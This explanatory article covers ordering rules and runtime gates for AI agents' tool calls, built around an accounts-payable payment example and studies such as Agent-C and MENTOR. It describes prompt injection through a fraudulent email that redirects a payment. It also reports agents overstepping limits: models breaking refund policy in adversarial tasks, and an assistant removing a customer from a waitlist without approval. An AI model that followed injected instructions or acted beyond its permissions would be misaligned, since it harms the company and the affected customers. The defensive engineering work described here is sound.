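# Ordering rules and prior approvals for the permissions of AI agents

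## Why the order of an agent's steps matters

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that fetches information, such as the text of an email, or changes something outside the model, such as the balance of a bank account. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on controlling agents, describes the loop in which an agent works. A control program gives the model its task and the history of calls and results so far. The model replies with the next call or declares the task complete, and the program runs the call and adds the result to the history. Because no programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance, an agent can handle tasks that nobody foresaw, but it can also take ordinary steps in the wrong order.

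A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model only writes the request, and other software carries it out. Because of this separation, software outside the model can hold every call until a decision on it arrives, as *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes. The component that allows or refuses each call is the gate. A permission is the right to have a given tool call carried out, and the trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's calls, their results and any approvals. The session is the stretch of activity whose trace is available to a rule. It might be one task or one working day, so a check the agent made in yesterday's session may not count today.

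An ordering rule allows or forbids a tool call based on the trace so far. The simpler alternative is an allowlist, a fixed list of tools that the agent may use at any point and any number of times.

### Two runs with the same tools

For example, an agent in a company's accounts-payable office might have four tools. The `read_inbox` tool fetches new messages and invoices, and `look_up_supplier` fetches a supplier's entry in the company's register, including the bank account on file. The `request_approval` tool sends a proposed payment to a member of the finance staff and returns their answer, and `pay` sends money to an account. An invoice for €4,800 arrives in the name of a regular supplier.

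| Step | Harmless run | Harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox`: finds the invoice | `read_inbox`: finds the invoice and a note that the supplier has changed banks |
| 2 | `look_up_supplier`: finds the account on file | `pay`: sends €4,800 to the account in the email |
| 3 | `request_approval`: a member of staff agrees | `look_up_supplier`: finds a different account on file |
| 4 | `pay`: sends €4,800 to the account on file | `request_approval`: a member of staff refuses, too late |

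Both runs use the same four tools, once each, so an allowlist that includes all four permits both runs, and one that omits `pay` blocks both. An ordering rule can allow one run and block the other by permitting `pay` only after the agent has looked up this supplier and a member of staff has approved the payment, and only to the account in the register. Without the restriction on the account, an agent could look up the supplier, get approval and still pay the account from the email.

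The company could instead write every supplier's account number into a fixed rule, which would stop this particular fraud. But somebody would have to keep this second register up to date, and the agent could still pay without approval.

Tiffany and colleagues describe the same problem with a tool called `send_money`. An agent needs the tool when the user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy for a general-purpose agent must either permit the tool and risk theft or forbid it and prevent the refund. Even a list of permitted tools written just for the refund task would let the agent send any amount to anyone, because the right recipient and amount aren't known until the agent has read the transaction history.

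They also measured how many attacks an allowlist misses. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether the rules still allowed any sequence of calls that would carry out each attack. AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in settings such as banking and travel, pairs tasks with attacks that mostly need a tool the task does not. Allowlists written for each task stopped 82.7 to 86.8 per cent of these attacks, depending on the model, and history-aware rules stopped 93.2 to 95.2 per cent. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks, the researchers wrote attacks that use the same tools as the task. With one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, allowlists stopped only 32.4 per cent of these attacks, while history-aware rules stopped 64.6 per cent. The accounts-payable example resembles the Toolathlon attacks, since the job and the fraud both need `pay`.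 The figures do not isolate the effect of order, because the history-aware rules also restricted the arguments of each call, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

An attacker can start a run like the harmful one through prompt injection, by planting instructions in material that the agent will read. The model then follows them as if they came from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes phishing emails that trick an email-monitoring agent into downloading malware. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that each call in a sequence caused by prompt injection can look ordinary.

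Agents can also get the order wrong without an attacker. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) starts from the reliability problem that a model may choose a likely next action instead of the correct one. In its example, a workflow verifies identity, validates the account, approves the transaction and then executes the transfer. If an agent skips to the transfer, its request may still look valid to the receiving system.

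### Actions, permissions and autonomy

The accounts-payable rule orders actions within one task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of such a rule, from a company manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance between two cities before it books any transport, so a flight booking that breaks the manual at step 2 complies with it at step 5 if the agent has checked the distance in between. The check must also be for the journey being booked. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, just as looking up one supplier should not permit a payment to another.

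An agent can also gain and lose permissions during a session. The accounts-payable agent might start the day without `pay` and gain it for a single payment once an approval is on record. It might also lose `pay` when it opens a message from outside the company, because its next steps could follow a stranger's instructions. Tiffany and colleagues mention a precedent in conventional software, where a program works out from its trusted starting instructions which privileges it needs and drops the rest before processing data from the network.

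Order also matters over months, as an agent is given more autonomy. A company might let the agent only draft payments at first, later let it make small ones, and raise the limit if its record is good. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries (listed in CISA, 2026) backed this kind of approach in joint guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the advice as incremental deployment, limited to low-risk tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, reads it as making wider autonomy conditional on mature security controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend the same caution in testing, moving from simulations to sandboxes to pilots only when each stage has produced enough evidence of safety. A gate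 can check the trace to decide whether `pay` may run, but people have to judge whether an agent's track record justifies a higher payment limit.

### The case for fixing the order

Some actions cannot be undone, and a check made afterwards comes too late to prevent the damage. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and had no way to put the customer back. Singapore's framework for agents asks organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, and Fintech News Singapore's account of the framework gives payments as an example.

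Checking first is more valuable when an action is hard to reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs €5 of staff time and that a misdirected payment of €4,800 cannot be recovered. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is wrong and that the check would reveal it. Checking first is worthwhile when *p* × 4,800 > 5, or when *p* is above roughly one in a thousand. If the bank could recall the payment for a €50 fee, the condition would be *p* × 50 > 5, and *p* would have to be above one in ten. The same check can therefore be worthwhile before one action and wasteful before another, so ordering rules should focus on the steps that are hard to reverse and leave the others unrestricted.

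Stopping a call before it runs also wastes little work, because the agent can often recover if it still has a legitimate way forward. American Express describes a gate that refuses the premature transfer and returns the name of the missing step, so the agent can complete it, change its plan or pass the case to someone else. In the Toolathlon runs, Tiffany and colleagues found that each refusal added an average of 7 to 11 seconds of model time, and that the agent resolved 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. In AgentDojo, however, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, mostly because the gate had blocked the change the user wanted and there was no other way to make it.

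The order of steps also affects who has authority over a payment. In the harmful run, whoever writes the email in effect decides where the money goes. Under the ordering rule, an attacker who wrote that email would also have to tamper with the supplier register and get the payment past a member of staff.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed this idea among eight design principles for protecting stored information and called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. Once the keys are separated, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. They credited R. Needham with seeing in 1973 that the principle applied to computers, and gave as examples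 bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. When the keys belong to different people, this is a form of what auditors call separation of duties.

Saltzer and Schroeder extended the principle to any case in which access depends on two or more conditions, which covers a payment that depends on a look-up and an approval. An ordering rule also requires the conditions to be met in sequence. The keys of a safe-deposit box can turn in either order, but an approval given before the look-up applies to an account that nobody has checked. Their glossary contains a closer precedent for prior approval, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

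Two of their conditions apply directly to agents. The first, which they called complete mediation, is that every access must go through the check. An ordering rule is ineffective if an accounts-payable agent has a second, unguarded way to send money. The second is that the keys must be physically separate. If the employee who approves the payment sees only the agent's summary of the email, a single deception may mislead both the agent and the employee.

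### What ordering rules cost

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. In the Toolathlon runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a task took 679 seconds on average under history-aware rules and 548 seconds with no rules, about a quarter longer. On the short AgentDojo tasks, the averages ranged from 66 to 144 seconds across the four models, compared with 12 to 62 without rules. Nearly all of the extra time came from having a model write a new policy for each task. Once the policy was written, an ordinary check took less than a millisecond. Uchibeke, whose gate applies policies written in advance, reports a median of 53 milliseconds per decision. A company with a stable payment procedure can write its rules once and avoid most of the machine delay. This doesn't shorten the wait for a person to answer `request_approval`, which may run to hours.

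Rules also block legitimate work, an error known as a false denial. Tiffany and colleagues found that agents under their rules completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents. Some of the causes were trivial, such as a rule that required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, when the database held "London Luxury". The same could happen to a supplier whose trading name differs from its name in the register. Anand and colleagues found that a refusal can make matters worse if it doesn't tell the agent which step would comply, because the agent may repeat the blocked call until the task fails.

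Ordering rules can sometimes allow actions that a cruder control would refuse, because they can attach conditions to a dangerous tool instead of banning it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The allowlist for that task excluded the tool for sending email as too dangerous, so the task failed when the list called for a reply. The history-aware policy allowed the agent to send email only after it had read the list, and only to the list's sender.

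The burden on reviewers is harder to measure. Tiffany and colleagues return refusals to the agent because sending them to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto a person. Reid and colleagues warn that people who do have to decide may show automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it is usually right. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the framework on agents, asks for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles so that people would apply protections routinely and correctly. An accounts office that sends every €20 invoice for approval will record many approvals, but its reviewer will have less attention for the invoice that names a new bank account.

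## Writing an ordering rule that a machine can check

The instruction "get approval before you pay" is too vague for a gate, although a new employee in the accounts-payable office would understand it. It doesn't specify whether approval for one supplier covers another, how long an approval lasts, or whether one approval covers two payments, and a program can't fill these gaps with common sense. Anyone who writes the rule in a formal notation has to answer each question.

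### Testing every prefix

A prefix of a trace is the part of it up to a given step. An ordering rule is a yes-or-no test on prefixes, and a trace complies if every one of its prefixes passes. When the agent proposes a call, the gate adds the call to the steps that have already run and tests the resulting prefix. The shorter prefixes have already passed, so each call needs only one new test.

The fault in the harmful run is visible in the prefix that ends with the payment, which contains no look-up or approval. Checking only that the finished trace contains every required step would miss this fault, because the harmful run contains them all.

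The tests need names for events. Let `pay(p, a)` mean that the agent calls `pay` to send amount *a* to payee *p*, where *p* is a bank account and not just a name on an invoice. Let `approved(p, a)` mean that a member of staff approves that payment. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, then supplies the connecting words. Anand and colleagues write their travel rules with an operator called "weak until", and the same pattern gives a first version of the payment rule:

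`¬pay W approved`

The sign ¬ means "not". The operator W requires its left side to hold at every step until its right side occurs. It is called weak because the right side may never occur, and then the left side must hold to the end. A morning with no approvals and no payments therefore complies. The ordinary "until" also requires the approval to happen. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses this stricter reading in a refund example, where the rule both forbids refunds before an approval and requires an approval to occur. In an accounts office, the stricter reading would make a morning without invoices a violation, because there would be nothing to approve.

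A bigger problem with this first version is that it omits the payee and the amount, so the first approval of the day unlocks every later payment to anyone. Applying the rule separately to each pair of payee and amount fixes this, which gives `¬pay(p, a) W approved(p, a)`.

### Looking back from the payment

A gate makes its decision when the agent proposes a payment, so it is convenient to write the rule from that moment backwards:

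`pay(p, a) → ONCE approved(p, a)`

The arrow means "if … then", and ONCE means "now or at some earlier step". The rule must hold at every step for every *p* and *a*. It is equivalent to the weak-until rule for each pair, but it also describes the gate's search through the log for a matching approval.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* writes rules of this form in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that variables such as *p* can stand for any payee, and "metric" means that the operators can carry time limits. The paper also tests how much it helps to name the payee in a rule, using recorded AgentDojo banking runs by GPT-4o. The recordings contain no approvals, so a rule requiring one simply flagged transfers. It caught 79.2 per cent of the successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent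 from earlier account data caught 70.0 per cent and flagged 6 harmless runs. With only 25 harmless runs, the size of the gain is uncertain, but a larger comparison across many models found a difference in the same direction.

An approval can also go stale. A time window deals with this:

`pay(p, a) → ONCE(≤ 24 h) approved(p, a)`

The same paper tests a window of this kind on a short invented log about exporting data. After a consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passes and an identical one at hour 48 fails. After a second consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes. The paper's prose requires a consent less than 24 hours old, while its formula also accepts one that is exactly 24 hours old. The difference hardly matters in practice, but someone reading only the prose would not notice that the rule has to either accept or reject a consent exactly 24 hours old.

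The window limits how old an approval can be, but not how many times the agent can use it. Suppose staff approve €4,800 for one invoice at nine o'clock. The agent could pay it at ten, at eleven and at noon, because the approval stays in the log and ONCE remains true. This can happen without fraud, since an agent that receives no confirmation from the bank may try again.

The repair is to require that no such payment has happened since the approval:

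`pay(p, a) → PREV (¬pay(p, a) SINCE approved(p, a))`

An expression of the form "X SINCE Y" is true if Y occurred at some step and X has held at every step after it. PREV moves the test back by one step. Without PREV, the proposed payment would count as a payment since the approval, and the gate would block every payment. The paper also uses SINCE in a rule for a smart building, which allows a temperature setting above 28 only if maintenance mode has come on and has not gone off since.

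The complete rule joins the two conditions:

`pay(p, a) → ONCE(≤ 24 h) approved(p, a) AND PREV (¬pay(p, a) SINCE approved(p, a))`

The time limit has to stay outside PREV because, if it were inside, it would measure the approval's age at the previous event, which might have been many hours before the payment.

### Five steps by hand

In the following trace, N is the supplier's account on file and X is the account from the fraudulent email. Staff approve one payment of €4,800 to N. Each column applies one version of the rule, and the SINCE column leaves out the time limit.

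| Step | Hour | Event | `¬pay W approved` | `ONCE` | `ONCE(≤ 24 h)` | `SINCE` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `approved(N, 4800)` | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | `pay(N, 4800)` | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 3 | 2 | `pay(X, 4800)` | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 3 | `pay(N, 4800)` | allow | allow | allow | refuse |
| 5 | 48 | `pay(N, 4800)` | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |

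At step 3, every version that names the payee finds no approval for X. At step 4, the ONCE test finds the approval from step 1 and stops there. The SINCE test finds the same approval but also finds the payment at step 2, so the approval is used up. The rule still needs the time limit as well as SINCE. If the agent had made its first payment at hour 48, the version in the SINCE column would have allowed it, but the complete rule would have refused it.

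The SINCE rule can wrongly block a payment when a supplier sends two genuine invoices for the same amount. If staff approve both and the agent then pays both, the gate allows the first payment and refuses the second, because a payment has occurred since the latest approval. Adding the invoice number as a third variable fixes this, as would issuing each approval as a single-use credential.

### The same rule as a state machine

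For one payee and one amount, the SINCE rule needs only two states:

```
                 approved(p, a)
   CLOSED  ─────────────────────────▶  OPEN
           ◀─────────────────────────
                   pay(p, a)
```

The machine starts in CLOSED. No arrow for `pay(p, a)` leaves that state, so the gate refuses the payment there. Every other event leaves the machine where it is. If the `pay(p, a)` arrow looped from OPEN back to OPEN instead of leading to CLOSED, the gate would allow unlimited payments instead of one, and the rule would be ONCE. Identical invoices cause trouble because a second approval that arrives in OPEN has no effect.

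Schneider called such a machine a security automaton in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). It has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of possible inputs, and a function that gives the next states for each state and input. An input with no next state is a violation.

A company with thousands of suppliers would not draw thousands of diagrams. Schneider replaces the drawing with variables and guarded commands, each of which pairs a condition with an update. The payment rule needs one variable, a set called `open` that holds the unused approvals:

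```
approved(p, a)                     →  add (p, a) to open
pay(p, a) and (p, a) is in open    →  remove (p, a) from open
```

A payment that matches neither line is a violation. In principle a security automaton may need unlimited memory, but Schneider saw no reason to expect this of practical policies. Here the gate stores only unused approvals, and with a time window it can discard them after a day.

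Software can translate a formula into a finite automaton. Xiao and colleagues rely on a standard result that every formula in their logic has an equivalent automaton, and they keep running totals, such as the number of refunds so far, in separate counters. A formula also has the same meaning in every correct checker. The runtime-verification study replayed 483 recorded attack chains through four monitors, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, and all four flagged the same 347. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors work, but it is not evidence that the formula matches what the company wanted.

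Someone still has to connect each event name to real software. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages covers only the operations its author has listed as sending, and a system may offer many, some of them obscure. If the accounts system can also pay through a batch upload, `pay` has to include it. The runtime-verification study had a version of this problem. It classified tools by fragments of their names, and the fragment "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched unrelated Slack tools. As a result, the monitor counted some ordinary calls as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

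Language models can draft the formulas from a written manual. Xiao and colleagues have a model fill in templates from a fixed vocabulary and then translate each formula back into English for a person to review. Anand and colleagues have one model write the rules and another write example traces with verdicts, and a program reports where the rules and the verdicts disagree. They say that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but not proof, and that even experts find this kind of translation difficult.

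### What a gate can guarantee

The payment rule is a safety property, which roughly means that something bad never happens. Every run that breaks a safety property has a finite prefix whose every possible continuation also breaks it. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) gives the example of access to a restricted file, which no later action can "un-access". Similarly, if the agent makes an unapproved payment and the bank returns the money, the agent still paid before anyone approved. Basin (2012) notes that rules that base access on history are safety properties.

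"The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property, which roughly means that it requires something good to happen eventually. Every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule, because the agent could still pay later, so a gate can never detect a violation at any step.

Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees just the steps so far and can respond only by halting the run. His argument relies on the monitor having no information about later steps.

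A runtime monitor checks one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that a secret must not influence a public output, because that depends on what the output would have been with a different secret.

The monitor also has to rule on each action without information about what happens next. Under a more lenient payment rule, approval could come after the payment. If the agent proposes an unapproved payment, staff might well approve it an hour later, but the run might also end right after the payment, with no approval. The monitor therefore has to stop the payment, even though some continuations would have complied. In practice it enforces the stricter rule that approval comes first.

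Finally, a monitor that rejects a run must do so after finitely many steps. A rule meets all three conditions exactly when every run that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of safety.

In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Likewise, an accounts-payable agent that reads the inbox all day and pays nobody complies with the payment rule. A monitor that refuses a single call instead of halting the whole run has the same limit. Schneider considered monitors that can also notify the program and let it try something else, and found that they enforce no additional policies.

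The theorem does not imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property. For example, "The agent pays each approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because a breach is final on day 31, but a monitor cannot enforce it because halting the agent does not stop time from passing. Schneider notes that this problem disappears if the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. The 24-hour window on approvals is also enforceable, because the gate only has to refuse late payments.

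Because agent sessions end, designers can partly get around the limit on liveness. Xiao and colleagues mark an unmet duty, such as confirming each refund, as pending during the session and record a failure if it is still unmet at the end. Anand and colleagues treat finishing as a call and refuse it while a duty remains open. "The agent does not finish before it has paid" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. The agent may still fail to pay, and Anand and colleagues' system stops after a preset number of calls.

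### Gates that hold back or add steps

Bauer and colleagues asked what a monitor could enforce if it could do more than halt a program. They defined the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions it did not attempt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the analysis to programs that may run forever in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They required a monitor to be sound, so that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it leaves the effects of a compliant run unchanged.

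The monitor gets most of its extra power from telling the program that an action has succeeded while holding the action back. If the sequence of held actions eventually complies, the monitor releases them all. If it never does, nothing reaches the outside world. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. This is not a safety property, because adding the record makes any finite run comply, but an edit automaton can enforce it by holding every action until the record appears.

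The same method makes the lenient payment rule enforceable. The gate holds the unapproved payment, inserts a call to `request_approval` if the agent has not made one, and releases the payment when staff approve it.

For runs that always end, edit automata can enforce any rule that a program can decide and that an empty run satisfies. Enforcement is harder for endless runs. Suppose the agent must eventually pay every approved invoice, and a new approval always arrives before the agent has paid the previous invoice. Even if the agent pays each invoice in turn, at least one is always outstanding, so a monitor that holds back the agent's actions until none are outstanding never releases anything.

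For agents, the more serious limit is that pretending often fails. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply and then decide that the email should not have gone out, because there is no reply unless the email is sent. A held payment raises the same problem when the agent's next step needs the bank's confirmation number. Insertion also has limits. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a signature that requires a private key the monitor lacks. Similarly, a gate that inserts a request for approval still needs the approver to answer it.

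### Rules that leave no way to finish

Companies rarely have just one rule. Schneider showed that when several monitors run together, they enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a call goes ahead only if all of them allow it. This lets a company write and maintain its rules separately. But each new rule can only reduce the set of permitted runs, and two reasonable rules can together block every run that completes the task.

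Suppose the data-protection officer decides that the agent may open a supplier's register entry only after staff have approved a payment to that supplier, because the entry contains bank details. The fraud team decides that the agent may request approval only after opening the entry, so that the reviewer sees the account on file. Opening the entry then requires an approval, which requires a request, which requires opening the entry, so none of these steps can happen. The agent can still read its inbox indefinitely without breaking either rule, so a test on any prefix of its run will pass. A consistency check will also pass, because a run in which the agent does nothing satisfies both rules.

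The company can detect the conflict if it also writes down the duty to pay. Xiao and colleagues test whether any single trace could satisfy all the rules and duties. If none can, their software lists every minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of requirements that can't all be met but could be if any one were removed. Here the core would contain the data-protection rule, the fraud team's rule, the rule that payment needs approval and the duty to pay. The duty should allow for refusals, as in "pay or record a refusal", because the agent can't meet a duty to "pay every invoice" if staff refuse one.

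Some dead ends appear only when something goes wrong outside the agent's control. Suppose one rule limits each approval to one payment, and another lets the agent request approval only once per invoice, so that it cannot pester staff until they agree. Normally, the agent asks, staff approve, and the agent pays and completes the task. A satisfiability test finds this trace and reports no conflict. But if the bank's system rejects the transfer, the `pay` call has still used up the approval. The gate then refuses a second payment because nobody has approved one, and refuses a second approval request because the agent has already made one for that invoice.

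Finding this requires a check that looks ahead and considers how the outside world might respond. Anand and colleagues turn the rules into a game on a graph, in which the agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and each position records what the rest of the run must still achieve. A call that breaks a rule leads to a position from which no compliant run can continue. The software works backwards from these positions and marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. Applied to the payment rules, the same analysis would show that after the failed transfer the agent must still pay but has no permitted call that could do so, and the company could discover this before any agent runs.

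One way to repair the rule is to let only confirmed payments use up an approval, so that the agent can retry a failed transfer. But if the bank had moved the money and only the confirmation was lost, the agent would pay twice. Another is to allow a second request after a failed transfer, which avoids an automatic double payment but requires a member of staff to check with the bank first.

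## Enforcing the order while the agent runs

Once a company has rules that leave the agent a way to finish its task, a gate has to check each call against them as the agent proposes it.

### One call through the gate

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has just read the email about the supplier's new bank account, and the model proposes `pay(X, 4800)`, where X is the account in the email. The gate first parses the model's text into a tool name and arguments. If the amount is missing or isn't a number, the gate rejects the call at once, because it can't test a rule about amounts without a numeric amount.

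The gate then gathers the facts that the rules mention. Many of them are in the trace, such as whether the agent has looked up this supplier and whether staff have approved this payment. Others are only in the systems behind the tools. The agent hasn't opened the supplier's register entry, so the trace doesn't contain the account on file, and the gate has to query the register itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that refunds customers only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. An agent may never have fetched the original payment method, so the paper's gate reads it from the order database through a small read-only function that the tool's developer provides.

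The gate evaluates the rules using these facts. The payment to X fails two checks, because nobody has approved it and X isn't the account on file. The gate refuses the call and returns a refusal message to the agent, which may include the reason or a suggestion to call `look_up_supplier` first. If the payment had passed, the gate would have run it and returned the bank's response.

Finally, the gate records the call. It must record calls that ran differently from calls it refused, because a refused `request_approval` must not unlock a payment. It must also record each call's result separately, since the result arrives later. If the agent proposes the payment while its approval request is still pending, the gate must refuse the payment, even if staff approve the request a minute later.

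### Checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues' gate, Agent-C, does part of this enforcement while the model is still generating text. A developer writes the rules with words such as Before and After. A Before rule names the restricted call, the cases it applies to, the earlier call it requires, and the conditions that connect the two calls. For the shop, one such rule requires the agent to have identified the customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

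Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true together. The formulas fix the past events and the proposed call but leave the future open, so the solver in effect looks for any continuation of the trace that would satisfy the rules. If nobody has approved `pay(X, 4800)`, a later approval would come too late, so the solver finds no such continuation and Agent-C discards the call. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver reaches no answer, which in the tests could happen after two minutes.

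Agent-C then makes the model try again. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, sampling each one from a range of options with different probabilities. If the developer runs the model on their own machines, Agent-C can delete the tokens of the forbidden call and sample a different call from the same point. Commercial providers generally don't allow this, so for their models Agent-C has to discard the whole reply and prompt the model again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B, and the agent followed every rule with both. On retail tasks, it completed 42.1 per cent with resampling, which discarded about 18 tokens per model call, and 36.5 per cent with prompting again, which discarded 257. If repeated attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons to the model's context.

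Agent-C also comes with a proof that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. Perfect conformance in the experiments is therefore expected, and mainly confirms that the software works. The proof assumes that no other process changes the underlying data during the check. In an accounts office, somebody might edit the supplier register between the check and the payment.

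The experiments reveal more about the cost to useful work. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a second model plays the customer, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment account. Across all of these tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The totals combine very different results:

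| Agent and setting | Conformance without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C, adversarial tasks | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

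Without Agent-C, Claude followed the rules in 93.0 per cent of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, although its prompt contained the policy. It broke the rules in the other 13, and in 5 of those it gave the customer the forbidden outcome. With Agent-C, neither model gave a customer the forbidden outcome.

Utility rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Kamath and colleagues count a task towards utility only if the agent both completes it and keeps every rule. If an agent opens an order before identifying the customer, the task scores zero, even if the agent then handles the request perfectly. A gate can therefore raise utility by making the agent do the same job in the right order, even if no more customers get what they asked for.

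The Agent-C evaluation also included two earlier systems for comparison, but only with Qwen3 models. DynaGuard is a language model that reads a policy in plain English and judges each call against it. AgentSpec is a language for writing rules by hand. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response, and ordinary software checks the rules. Across all tasks and three sizes of Qwen3, conformance was 37.8 per cent with no guard, 73.8 per cent with DynaGuard, 82.3 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

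DynaGuard made the agents less useful. On retail tasks with the largest Qwen3 model, utility fell from 25.5 per cent without a guard to 9.6 per cent, and DynaGuard still let an agent read out an order before identifying the customer. AgentSpec raised utility to 37.4 per cent and Agent-C to 53.3 per cent. On airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7 against 35.8 per cent. In one run under AgentSpec, the agent identified the customer correctly and then tried to open somebody else's order. Kamath and colleagues explain that systems like AgentSpec can't refer to the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. AgentSpec's results also depend on how well a rival team wrote its rules.

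Agent-C took longer than AgentSpec. With the largest Qwen3 model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no guard.

### Telling the agent what it may do next

Anand and colleagues designed MENTOR, the system behind the travel rules discussed earlier, to suggest a permitted call with each refusal so that the agent doesn't repeat the blocked one. In their example, a user wants to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The company manual requires the distance check, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

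| Step | Proposed call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Refuse; suggest checking the distance |
| 2 | Book a flight | Refuse; suggest checking the distance |
| 3 | Check the distance (700 km) | Allow; add a reminder that a booking is still due |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Refuse; suggest the same flight in economy |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allow; the agent may now finish |

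The suggestions come from the same game graph that MENTOR uses to find unsafe calls. At each position, the software also marks *progressing* calls, which bring the agent closer to meeting a duty. At the start, checking the distance is a progressing call, while booking and finishing are both unsafe. After the check, booking a flight is a progressing call. Checking the distance again is neither unsafe nor progressing, so MENTOR allows it and reminds the agent about the booking.

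The graph covers only the choice of tool, because an argument such as a passenger's name can take an unlimited number of values. A solver checks the arguments separately and searches for values that would comply, which is how MENTOR arrives at "economy" in step 4.

Agent-C allows a call if at least one possible continuation would comply, even if that depends on a tool returning a favorable result. MENTOR's analysis treats tool results as outside the agent's control. If the agent tries to finish before meeting a duty, Agent-C ends the session and marks it as an error, whereas MENTOR refuses and names a call that would help.

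MENTOR can give its advice as text, which Anand and colleagues call a prompt shield. With open models, it can also act as a token shield, which sets a token's probability to zero if the token could lead only to unsafe tools, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progressing tools.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This suits a company that repeats the same procedure every day. For example, the small open model Gemma 4 succeeded in 63 per cent of single runs on Operations, a set of 47 tasks that includes installing software, but it succeeded five times out of five on only 51 per cent of the tasks. The five-out-of-five rates for Operations and for 57 retail tasks were as follows:

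| Agent | Guard | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | 51% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 | DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 | Progent | 47% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 | AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 | MENTOR, token shield | 57% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 | MENTOR, prompt shield | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 62% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MENTOR, prompt shield | 77% | 40% |
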